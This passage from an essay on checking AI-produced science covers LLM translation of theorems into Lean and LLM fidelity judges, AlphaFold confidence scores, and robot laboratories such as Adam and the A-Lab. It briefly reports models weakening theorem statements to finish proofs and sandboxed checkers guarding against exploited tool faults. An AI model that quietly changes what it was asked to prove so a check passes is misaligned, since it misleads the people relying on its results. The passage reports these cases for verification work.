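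Newer models are much better at this. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, this time as the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts. Two models then reviewed the 54 rejections and classed only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the rest to GPT-5.2's judgment and some to defective textbook statements. The results should be read with caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the public textbooks in training. Still, an 80% failure rate is clearly out of date for undergraduate mathematics.

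### How well language models judge fidelity

If models could judge fidelity as reliably as the kernel judges proofs, people could leave the whole check to machines. The two-model rule seems at first to come close. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 59 translations from another system, Aristotle, and found agreement on 54 (91.5%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the rule accepted.

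However, most of the translations were right, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would also have scored well. The false-acceptance rate depends only on the wrong translations. Of the 53 translations that compiled, the reviewers considered six unfaithful, and the rule accepted two of those. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a third is far higher than the kernel's rate.

*Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful*, a small independent test, evaluates a weaker judge, the open model Qwen3.6-27B. In a set of 1,381 translations of mostly undergraduate problems, the model accepted 13.7% of the unfaithful translations. In a set of 158 mostly graduate-level translations, it accepted 37.3% of the unfaithful ones and all of the faithful ones.

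With error rates like these, the source of a statement matters, just as the source of a proof matters to a human referee. If 40% of the translations are wrong to begin with, about 20% of those Qwen accepts at the 37.3% error rate will be wrong. If only 2% are wrong to begin with, less than 1% of the accepted translations will be.

Models are more useful for finding statements that a person should read. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. A person would have to check about three reports to find one real error, which is tolerable when the statements are short.

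Human judges are not perfectly reliable either. One textbook statement that the agent translated concerns a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses, which must contain the identity matrix. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

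Lean can sometimes help catch unfaithful translations. Zhang and colleagues used it to show that the human majority had accepted at least three of them. They also had a prover compare pairs of translations of the same statement by searching for proofs that each implies the other. The prover found both proofs for 113 of 183 pairs. A failed search doesn't show that two translations differ, and equivalent translations could share a mistake. But a disagreement between translations is a good reason for someone to look more closely.

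### A statement fixed in advance

The simplest protection against a changed statement is to write it down before anyone tries to prove it. A trusted person puts the theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover submits a separate solution file. Comparator, a checking tool for Lean, then compares the two. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a solution that passes

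- proves the same statement as the challenge file,
- uses only axioms on a list of permitted ones, and
- has a proof that the kernel accepts.

Comparator runs the solution in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the check. Users can also turn on a second kernel.

This deals with extra axioms and quiet changes to the theorem, and it makes tool faults much harder to exploit. It does not catch errors in the challenge file. If the file contained CombiBench's impossible assumption, Comparator would pass a proof that exploited it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) recommended challenge files for open problems and gave the same warning. At the time, he considered tools like Comparator "at best, in beta". Lean's own benchmark now uses Comparator to check every submitted solution automatically, and on the benchmark's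 page Lean promises careful review of each new problem before it is added.

Challenge files suit famous problems best. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer thought people had already scrutinized the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis thoroughly. Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a preprint is a much harder case, because the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Many of the results in OpenAI's October release are probably closer to Chow's case. Nobody had written those statements in Lean beforehand for others to criticize, so the check has to come afterwards.

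### Reading the statement

An expert therefore has to read the statement. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for translating textbooks and papers into Lean, where a human expert compares the variables, assumptions and conclusion of every theorem used as a proof target with the passage it came from. Models may help sort the statements, but their approval doesn't count, because a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement. In the textbook part of the evaluation, the expert found no statement that needed changing.

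Reading the statement is far less work than refereeing a proof, but the meaning of even a short statement depends on definitions elsewhere. Definitions in Mathlib are fairly safe because many people have used them and would have run into mistakes. New definitions have to be read along with the statement. Joseph Myers noted in the forum discussion that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, needed over 4,000 lines of supporting files that Mathlib didn't yet have. The Yang–Mills physicists took 15 days, a long time for reading a theorem.

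Readers can find some errors by trying extreme cases. Trying the empty set reveals the missing assumption in the Extreme Value Theorem, and trying zero reveals the problems in CombiBench and FormalMath. A suspiciously easy proof is another warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's open problem number 124 because the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mismatch until the system found a trivial proof.

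People can also instruct the model not to alter the statement. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid the model to weaken a theorem to finish a proof and tell it to leave the proof open instead. This probably helps, but someone still has to check that the model complied.

The reader needs to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. A mathematician who didn't know how Lean defines the inverse of a matrix could easily approve the matrix statement, and a Lean programmer who didn't know the Extreme Value Theorem might not notice the swapped conclusion. Glazer considered a referee who is reviewing a paper that leaves one technical lemma to Lean and who doesn't know what still needs checking. He thought the best advice was probably to consult a Lean expert.

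## How AlphaFold's predictions came to be trusted

Experiments produce correct protein structures slowly but steadily, and since 1994 structural biologists have held some of them back to test prediction methods. They need these tests because no program can check whether a predicted structure is right the way the Lean kernel checks a proof.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months. Laboratories deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. It relies heavily on related sequences from other organisms, because residues that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together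 during evolution.

### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests predictions of protein structure every two years. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) describes the procedure. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure tell the organisers, who publish only the sequence. The laboratories must keep their data out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the predictions have been submitted. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. Nobody may assess a category in which they are competing.

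Before CASP, developers usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this can bias a method towards the known answers even when its developers are careful.

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, where GDT stands for global distance test. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can, then measures how far the central carbon atom of each residue is from its true position. If *P*₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

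GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

A prediction scores 85 if 60% of its residues are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å. For scale, the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

Biologists treat a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. Predictions rarely reached it before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so on most targets, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by DeepMind researchers (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets from 110 groups. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report almost no improvement on single proteins since 2022. They think the scores have probably reached the limit set by experimental uncertainty. Groups could win by beating AlphaFold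 only slightly, and most of the successful ones had built their methods around it.

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target it assessed. Complexes, in which several proteins bind together, were harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize are especially difficult, probably because the two partners have not evolved together, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless someone had already solved a related structure.

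The first results of the 2026 round, CASP17, came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. The report's information comes from the supercomputer center and includes placings but no scores, so the 2024 round is still the better guide to accuracy.

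In the call for targets for CASP17, the 2026 round, the organisers gave laboratories a rule of thumb that a protein AlphaFold 3 already predicts well is probably too easy. This is a sensible way to use a limited supply of unpublished structures, but it means the average score won't be a fair estimate of how well the methods do on ordinary proteins.

### What the confidence scores mean

CASP tests a method, but a biologist with a prediction for one protein also has to decide how much to trust it, and which parts.

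AlphaFold helps users judge its predictions by estimating its own errors. It gives each residue a score called pLDDT, or predicted LDDT. LDDT measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the distances between a residue and its neighbours in the predicted structure match those in the experimental one. It can't be calculated without an experimental structure, so AlphaFold estimates it. Users usually read a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low.

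Because LDDT compares only distances between nearby atoms, a high pLDDT doesn't show that distant parts of the protein are correctly placed relative to each other. Predicted aligned error (PAE) addresses this by estimating, for each pair of residues, how many ångströms out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned on the other.

Suppose a protein has two compact parts, or domains, joined by a loose stretch of chain. In this invented example, pLDDT is about 93 in each domain and about 40 in the stretch between them, while PAE is around 3 Å for pairs of residues within the same domain and 25 Å for pairs in different domains. A biologist could rely on the predicted shape of each domain, but not on the angle between them. The displayed structure would still show the domains at a definite angle, so it is important to check the PAE as well.

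Common cut-offs are a pLDDT above 70 and a PAE below 5 Å, according to *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions*. For complexes, users also check ipTM, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how accurately AlphaFold has placed the proteins relative to each other. They treat a prediction with an ipTM above 0.8 as confident and one below 0.6 as probably wrong.

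Low-confidence predictions can be useful too. Many proteins contain disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold tends to give these a low pLDDT and a high PAE. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that this makes AlphaFold one of the best available predictors of disorder. They also describe a group that used PAE to choose which newly designed proteins to make in the laboratory. Requiring an average PAE below 10 Å between the designed protein and its target raised the success rate 8- to 30-fold.

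This only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often, or how nearly, the predictions are right. CASP tests this separately. Its organisers consider a structure to be of very limited value without a reliable estimate of its accuracy, and they have found groups' estimates for their own predictions consistently reliable. In DeepMind's tests, pLDDT was as likely to be too high as too low, and its correlation with the true LDDT was 0.76.

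### Comparing 102 predictions with crystal data

Most accuracy tests compare a prediction with a structure from the PDB, but that structure is itself an interpretation. In X-ray crystallography, researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of its electron density, and build a model of the atoms that fits the map. Parts of the map may be unclear, and some researchers had argued that AlphaFold could be right where it disagrees with the PDB structure.

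Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing predictions directly with the maps. They began with 215 structures from December 2021 to May 2022, after AlphaFold 2's release. They recalculated the maps without the deposited models and kept the 102 cases that best fit the X-ray data.

Agreement between a map and a model is measured as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models. Part of the gap came from predictions that were right locally but slightly bent overall. Warping each prediction to bring it closer to the deposited model raised the average only to 0.67. So where predictions and deposited models disagreed, the deposited models were generally the better description of what was in the crystal.

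Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement could reflect different conditions. To allow for that, the team also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein in two crystal forms. The table gives the distance between the central carbon atoms of matching residues.

| | Median difference | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
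| Prediction, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores are informative, since the error rises steadily as confidence falls. But even the residues predicted with the most confidence differ from experiment by about twice as much as two experiments differ from each other. One in ten of them is off by more than 2 Å, and a few are off by far more. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the typical error together with the share of very large errors, rather than a single average.

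A pLDDT cut-off of 90 also misses many errors. Because 86% of the residues in this sample scored above 90, the 10% of them that were badly placed made up about two-thirds of all badly placed residues. Accepting every residue above 90 therefore had a false-acceptance rate of roughly 66%. The rate would be lower in a sample with more low-scoring residues. For most users the 10% matters more, because it is the share of errors among the residues they would accept.

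The team also examined side chains, which stick out from the main chain and often do the protein's chemical work. They moved each predicted side chain onto the deposited main chain so that bends elsewhere in the protein wouldn't count against it. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains were in a clearly different position from the deposited model, including 7% that were incompatible with the map. For the pairs of crystal forms, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%.

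Errors were just as common in the parts that biologists care about most. The papers describing the 102 structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and the predicted side chain was incompatible with the map for 53 of them, again 7%.

None of this would be obvious from looking at the predictions, because a wrong structure can still be chemically plausible throughout. By the usual checks on bond angles and side-chain positions, the predictions looked slightly better than the deposited models. 0.2% of their side chains were in unusual conformations, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models.

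### What AlphaFold 2 leaves out

Some errors were unavoidable because AlphaFold 2 takes only sequences as input. It has no information about ligands (molecules that bind to the protein), metal ions, chemical modifications to the residues, or conditions such as temperature and acidity, all of which can change a protein's shape. One protein in the sample, 7e1d, exists as a pair of chains that swap parts with each other, but AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain.

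Cutting a sequence short can cause similar trouble, as Yuan and colleagues show with a target from a bird virus. The laboratory used a fragment containing one whole domain and part of the next. In the experiment, the partial domain folded back onto the whole one, but most predictions kept it as an extended helix, much as it probably is in the full protein.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, accepts ligands and some modifications as input. In CASP16 it placed drug-like molecules more accurately than any competing group did, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that results in this category often fell short of experimental accuracy. Ligands therefore remain a problem, though a smaller one than at the time of Terwilliger's study.

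The study has two limits. First, its proteins were easier than average for AlphaFold. In the predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70, although many of those below 70 probably belong to disordered stretches. In a larger comparison by DeepMind, the median error per protein was 2.3 Å, compared with 1.0 Å in this study. Second, the 102 maps describe proteins in crystals, where their shape may differ from their shape in a cell.

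Whether these errors matter depends on what the biologist wants to do. An error of 1 Å has little effect on a comparison of distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it can spoil attempts to work out how a drug fits into a pocket. Paul Adams, who co-wrote the study, told Berkeley Lab that for drug design of this kind "there is no substitute for experimental data".

### How predictions feed back into experiments

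Crystallographers can use a predicted structure even if some of its details are wrong. An X-ray detector records the strength of each diffracted beam but not its phase, which describes how its wave lines up with the others, and crystallographers need both to map the crystal's electron density. In a technique called molecular replacement, they place a model of a similar protein in the crystal, calculate the phases it would produce, and combine them with the measured strengths to get a first map.

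The model has to resemble the real protein closely, so crystallographers used to need a similar structure that had already been solved. AlphaFold predictions now often serve instead, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite cases in which they worked after every model from the PDB had failed. Crystallography software also uses the confidence scores, deleting the parts with a low pLDDT before the search. Some programs use PAE to split a prediction into domains and place each one separately.

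*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023) describes a tool from Terwilliger's group that automates the whole process. The tool predicts the structure, places the prediction in the crystal, rebuilds it to fit the map, and then predicts again using the rebuilt version.

If the phases come from a wrong model, they pull the map towards that model, and the map can seem to confirm the error. Crystallographers guard against this with what is in effect a small blind test inside each experiment. They leave a small share of the X-ray measurements out of the fitting, then check how well the finished model predicts them. The mismatch is called the free *R* value, and a lower value is better. Terwilliger's 102 cases were the ones with a free *R* of 0.30 or less.

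The data can also reveal a local mistake. In the protein with PDB code 7vgm, AlphaFold placed the side chain of residue 32 almost 4 Å from its position in the deposited model. The map averaged 2.8 at the deposited atoms and 0.1 at the predicted ones, on a scale where 0 is the average for the whole map and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The estimated probability that the prediction fit better was below one in ten billion. The team had used AlphaFold's own prediction to make the map, so any bias would have favoured the predicted position.

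Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, often produces maps that are too blurry to show individual atoms. Researchers used maps with a resolution of only 12 to 23 Å to reconstruct most of the nuclear pore complex, a huge assembly that controls what enters the cell's nucleus. They fitted AlphaFold models of the individual proteins into the maps, which showed how the proteins were arranged, and took the fine detail from the models.

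Predictions sometimes help correct experimental structures too. In CASP16, an assessor compared predicted and experimental structures and, from that comparison, suggested improvements to three of the experimental ones. Neither source should therefore be treated as infallible, though Terwilliger's results suggest that the experimental structure is usually the safer choice.

### Where the confidence scores fail

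Most of the recent problems concern complexes, where users rely on ipTM. ipTM estimates how similar the predicted structure is to the true one, so an ipTM of 0.8 does not mean the prediction has an 80% chance of being right. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, measured the difference between ipTM and this probability. They used DockQ, a standard measure of the contact between proteins, where a score counts as acceptable from 0.23, medium from 0.49 and high from 0.80.

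Among all predictions above a given ipTM, the share that met a quality standard varied a lot across the three standards. A single ipTM value therefore can't be the probability of meeting each of them. Users who read ipTM as a probability overestimate how many of their predictions are good, especially if they need high quality.

The remedy is fairly simple. For a standard *t*, take predictions whose true quality is known and fit a function

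*g*ₜ(*s*) = probability that DockQ is at least *t*, given a confidence score of *s*.

The function's only constraint is that it can never fall as *s* rises, so the predictions stay in the same order, except that some may become tied. The corrected scores closely matched the observed success rates on antibody complexes and on a general set of complexes.

However, the correction is specific to the kind of protein. When Sagadinov and colleagues fitted it on the general set and applied it to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold Database, it did worse than the uncorrected ipTM at the acceptable and medium standards. Refitting it on about 30 of those complexes improved the calibration at all three standards. So a laboratory that works with an unusual family of proteins probably needs a few dozen experimental structures from that family before it can read the scores as probabilities.

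AlphaFold usually generates several candidate structures, and users take the one it ranks highest. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) tested this practice on 100 proteins unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2, particularly on complexes, but neither system's confidence scores reliably identified its best candidate.

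In *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson (2026) found the same problem. Generating more candidates made it more likely that at least one was good, but picking it out remained difficult. They traced the difficulty to PAE, the predicted errors from which AlphaFold calculates ipTM. When they substituted accurate error values, the same formula ranked the candidates almost perfectly. AlphaFold 3 also did considerably worse on complexes whose structures were unlike any in its training data.

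AlphaFold's confidence scores can also change from run to run. *Predicting the protein interaction landscape of a free-living bacterium with pooled-AlphaFold3* (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 twice on 314 pairs of proteins, changing only the random seed. The ipTM score, corrected for protein size, differed by more than 0.1 for 52 pairs and by more than 0.4 for eight. A shift of 0.4 can move a pair from "probably wrong" to "confident". Running a prediction several times is an easy way to find such cases, and averaging the runs improved the results modestly.

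Researchers can also test the scores on proteins that don't exist. Gene-finding software sometimes translates DNA that no cell uses, and the AntiFam database collects these spurious sequences. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (2026) ran them through three systems. The average pLDDT was 57 for AlphaFold 2 and 65 for AlphaFold 3, both below the usual cut-off of 70. But for sequences of 50 residues or fewer, the averages were 71 and 81. Some of these short chains might form a simple helix, so the confidence may not always be misplaced. Still, a user who takes a high pLDDT as evidence that a short protein is real will often be wrong, and more often with the newer system.

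Other evidence is more favourable. Yuan and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 better than AlphaFold 2 at estimating confidence and choosing among models of single proteins, and the CASP16 organisers found the best specialised methods largely effective at selecting predicted complexes with accurate contacts. Overall, pLDDT seems fairly dependable for ordinary single proteins. Users have more reason for caution with ipTM, very short sequences, and anything far from the training data.

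### Trusting predictions that nobody has checked

The AlphaFold Database grew to 214 million predicted structures in 2022. CASP used about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, most of them before AlphaFold 2 existed. Even if every target had tested AlphaFold, that would be one test for roughly every 165,000 predictions. Experimental structures in the PDB allow many more comparisons, but most proteins in the AlphaFold Database have no experimental structure.

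A biologist who downloads a prediction is usually relying on evidence about other proteins. The method did well in blind tests, this prediction has a high confidence score, and predictions with similar scores have mostly agreed with experiments when checked. This guarantee is weaker than a kernel check, but the confidence scores make it more useful than a single error rate for the whole method, because they show which parts of the prediction are more likely to be wrong.

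The same approach now extends to complexes. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including Google DeepMind and NVIDIA has added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the database. The project benchmarked its confidence scores on 691 predicted pairs, a small number for two million predictions. Of these, 324 were complexes with experimental support and the rest were controls that should not bind. Sagadinov and colleagues found that, on 304 of the supported complexes, the uncorrected ipTM was reasonably well calibrated for acceptable and medium quality, but far off for high quality. The predictions are therefore more reliable for showing roughly where two proteins touch than for giving the exact positions of their atoms.

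Users run their own checks when a particular prediction matters. One group used AlphaFold to predict how midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, grips its targets. In the predicted structure, midnolin appeared to clamp onto one short strand of the target. When the group mutated or deleted that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound to them. The group thus confirmed the main point of the prediction with an ordinary laboratory test, without determining the full structure experimentally.

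These spot checks protect the individual user, and the published ones gradually reveal where the method fails, as they did for antibodies and short sequences. But laboratories tend to study proteins that are medically important or easy to work with, and they probably follow up confident predictions more often than doubtful ones. The errors they find are therefore not a representative sample of the errors in the database.

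The arrangement also depends on a supply of answers that the predictors haven't seen. Structural biology has one because laboratories solve new structures for their own reasons, whereas people who test interpretability agents mostly have to construct the hidden answers themselves. Even in biology, the answers are becoming less independent of AlphaFold. By January 2023, about 850 PDB entries came from papers that had used AlphaFold, and a crystallographer who starts from a prediction may leave some of its errors in the finished structure. The X-ray data limit these errors, but least where the electron density map is unclear, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether AlphaFold was right.

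## Robot scientists and the experiments that check them

Structural biologists can test AlphaFold against structures that laboratories were going to solve anyway. When a machine proposes a hypothesis about something nobody is measuring, such as what an unstudied gene does, someone has to run an experiment to test it. A robot scientist runs that experiment itself. Its software proposes the hypotheses and plans the tests, robots carry them out, and software then interprets the results and decides what to try next.

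### Adam and the missing yeast genes

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) introduced Adam, a system of robots and computers that studies yeast. Adam looked for the genes that encode "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know yeast has but have not traced to specific genes.

In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010), Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues explain how Adam, which they helped to build, chose its candidates. Adam took an orphan enzyme from a computer model of yeast metabolism, looked up the genes that encode it in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene encodes the enzyme. For the enzyme 2A2OA, according to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam's database contained one known gene, from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled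 it, so Adam had three hypotheses.

A robot can't observe directly what a gene encodes, so Adam derived a second hypothesis about something it could measure. Sparkes and colleagues give this pair as an example:

```
encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25')
affects growth('C00108', 'YBR166C')
```

The top line means that the gene YBR166C encodes the enzyme with catalogue number 1.1.1.25. The bottom line means that adding the compound C00108 should change how yeast without that gene grows.

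To test this, Adam grew yeast without the gene and normal yeast, each with and without the compound. The compound might help or harm any yeast, so the useful quantity is a difference between differences. If *g* is the growth rate, it is

(*g* without the gene, compound added − *g* without the gene, no compound) − (*g* normal, compound added − *g* normal, no compound).

This should be close to zero if the gene has nothing to do with the compound. Adam grew several copies of each combination and measured how cloudy the liquid became, since more cells make it cloudier. Software then extracted the growth rate and other features from the growth curves and used a statistical model to decide whether the differences were real.

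Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The team then verified three of the 12 with manual experiments and found evidence for another six by searching the literature more thoroughly. The remaining three seem to have rested on Adam's work alone. The abstract of *The Automation of Science* mentions only the manual experiments, which could give the impression that people had repeated all of Adam's work. The independent evidence in the literature makes the six conclusions it supports more likely to be right, but it also means that part of the answer was already published, outside the databases Adam used.

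Adam also got one hypothesis wrong. It predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and it tested this with 11 compounds. The growth differences appeared as predicted. But YIL033C encodes part of a protein kinase, which regulates metabolism, and losing that could produce the same differences. Adam's model contained no kinase regulation, so the software had no way to consider this explanation. (The gene may do both jobs, and some evidence supports that.)

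Deleting a gene and observing the effect on growth is an ablation, and it has the same weaknesses as ablation in interpretability, including backups that hide the effect. Sparkes and colleagues suspect that some of the yeast genes had escaped notice because duplicate genes with overlapping functions compensated for their loss, as the backup heads compensated for ablated heads in GPT-2 small.

Adam's successor, Eve, was still under development in 2010. It later identified new drug candidates for *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*. A drug candidate needs far more checking than a gene function does, because a compound that works in a laboratory test still has to be tested for safety and effectiveness in people.

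### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the lab on 58 target compounds. All came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures, and none had an entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. Calculations predicted that they would be stable or nearly so.

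For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, by analogy with similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the software estimated that the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm worked out which intermediate reactions had occurred and proposed ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones.

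For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the original route went through two intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom to drive the last step. The algorithm found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days. The team reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 targets (71%) and described the compounds as novel. Two more targets formed after people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures.

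These claims depended on how the software interpreted the X-ray patterns. Protein crystallographers usually work with a single crystal and record thousands of separate beams. In a powder, tiny crystals point in every direction, so the measurement produces a single graph of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

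A neural network first compared each pattern with simulated ones. It had been trained on 200 simulated patterns each for the target and every known compound made of the relevant elements. The software ran the network 100 times, with a random half of its connections switched off each time, and used the share of runs that gave the same answer as its confidence. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture should produce and adjusts properties such as the crystal dimensions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

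A good match shows that the proposed compound could have produced the pattern. Other compounds might also match it, which is common in this group of materials.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same crystal structure and can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium share the same positions. The positions form a regular grid, but sodium or potassium occupies each one at random. Chemists call this compositional disorder. In an ordered compound, the elements alternate in a fixed pattern.

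The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard calculations can't handle a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. A known disordered material can therefore be missing from the database while an ordered version of it appears there as a new prediction. For example, chemists already knew a material with the same composition as the A-Lab target MgTi₂NiO₆, in which magnesium and nickel share their positions at random. The Materials Project version has the same overall structure, but with the two metals in separate positions.

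X-rays can sometimes distinguish the two, because ordering may add peaks to the pattern or change their heights. In simple cases, the height of an added peak is proportional to

(*f*₁ − *f*₂)²,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the strengths with which the two elements scatter X-rays. These depend mainly on the number of electrons. Another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, should have tin and antimony in an ordered arrangement. In this compound both are ions with 46 electrons, so the difference is almost zero and the added peaks nearly disappear. The ordered compound and the known disordered one have almost identical patterns, and no amount of care with the fitting would reliably separate them.

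For other targets, the diffraction pattern could have shown whether the compound was ordered. An ordered version of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, for example, would produce a strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements don't show one.

In a Chemistry World (2024) article, Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, attributed the misreading to software that didn't account for elements substituting for each other at random. When it found a familiar structure with a different composition, it classified the product as a new compound. She said that until AI systems can handle this, someone with the relevant knowledge has to analyse the data and compare it with the literature.

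### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised concerns on social media soon after the paper came out. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested they analyse it together, which led to Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined all 43 compounds, focusing on the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of these, and some had several.

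| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The structure in the team's data files is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound is correctly identified but already in the ICSD | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

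The estimate that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials comes from the third row. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

The team's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ was poor and misleading, and it left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with a mixture of four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients.

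Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two targets that needed human help. The predicted ordered version should have a peak at about 21 degrees, which is absent, and the team's own data file contains a disordered structure. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the mixed crystal changes almost in step with its composition. It is 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The team's file gives 4.203 Å, so the share of magnesium is about

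(4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74.

That is close to the three-quarters in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. The sample probably had the intended composition but belonged to a series of mixed oxides that chemists have studied for many years.

Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that the team used fitting to look for evidence that the target was present, without also asking whether known materials could explain the pattern equally well. If they can, there is no need to assume a new one. This seems a fair standard in a field with about 200,000 catalogued entries. The case against compounds like the tin–antimony one rests mostly on this argument, because the X-ray data can't rule out the ordered version.

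The critique has limits. It was done without the original measurements, using data reconstructed from the published graphs, and it does not present its fits as definitive. It also does not claim that the predicted ordered compounds are impossible to make, and a different recipe might produce them.

### The reply and the correction

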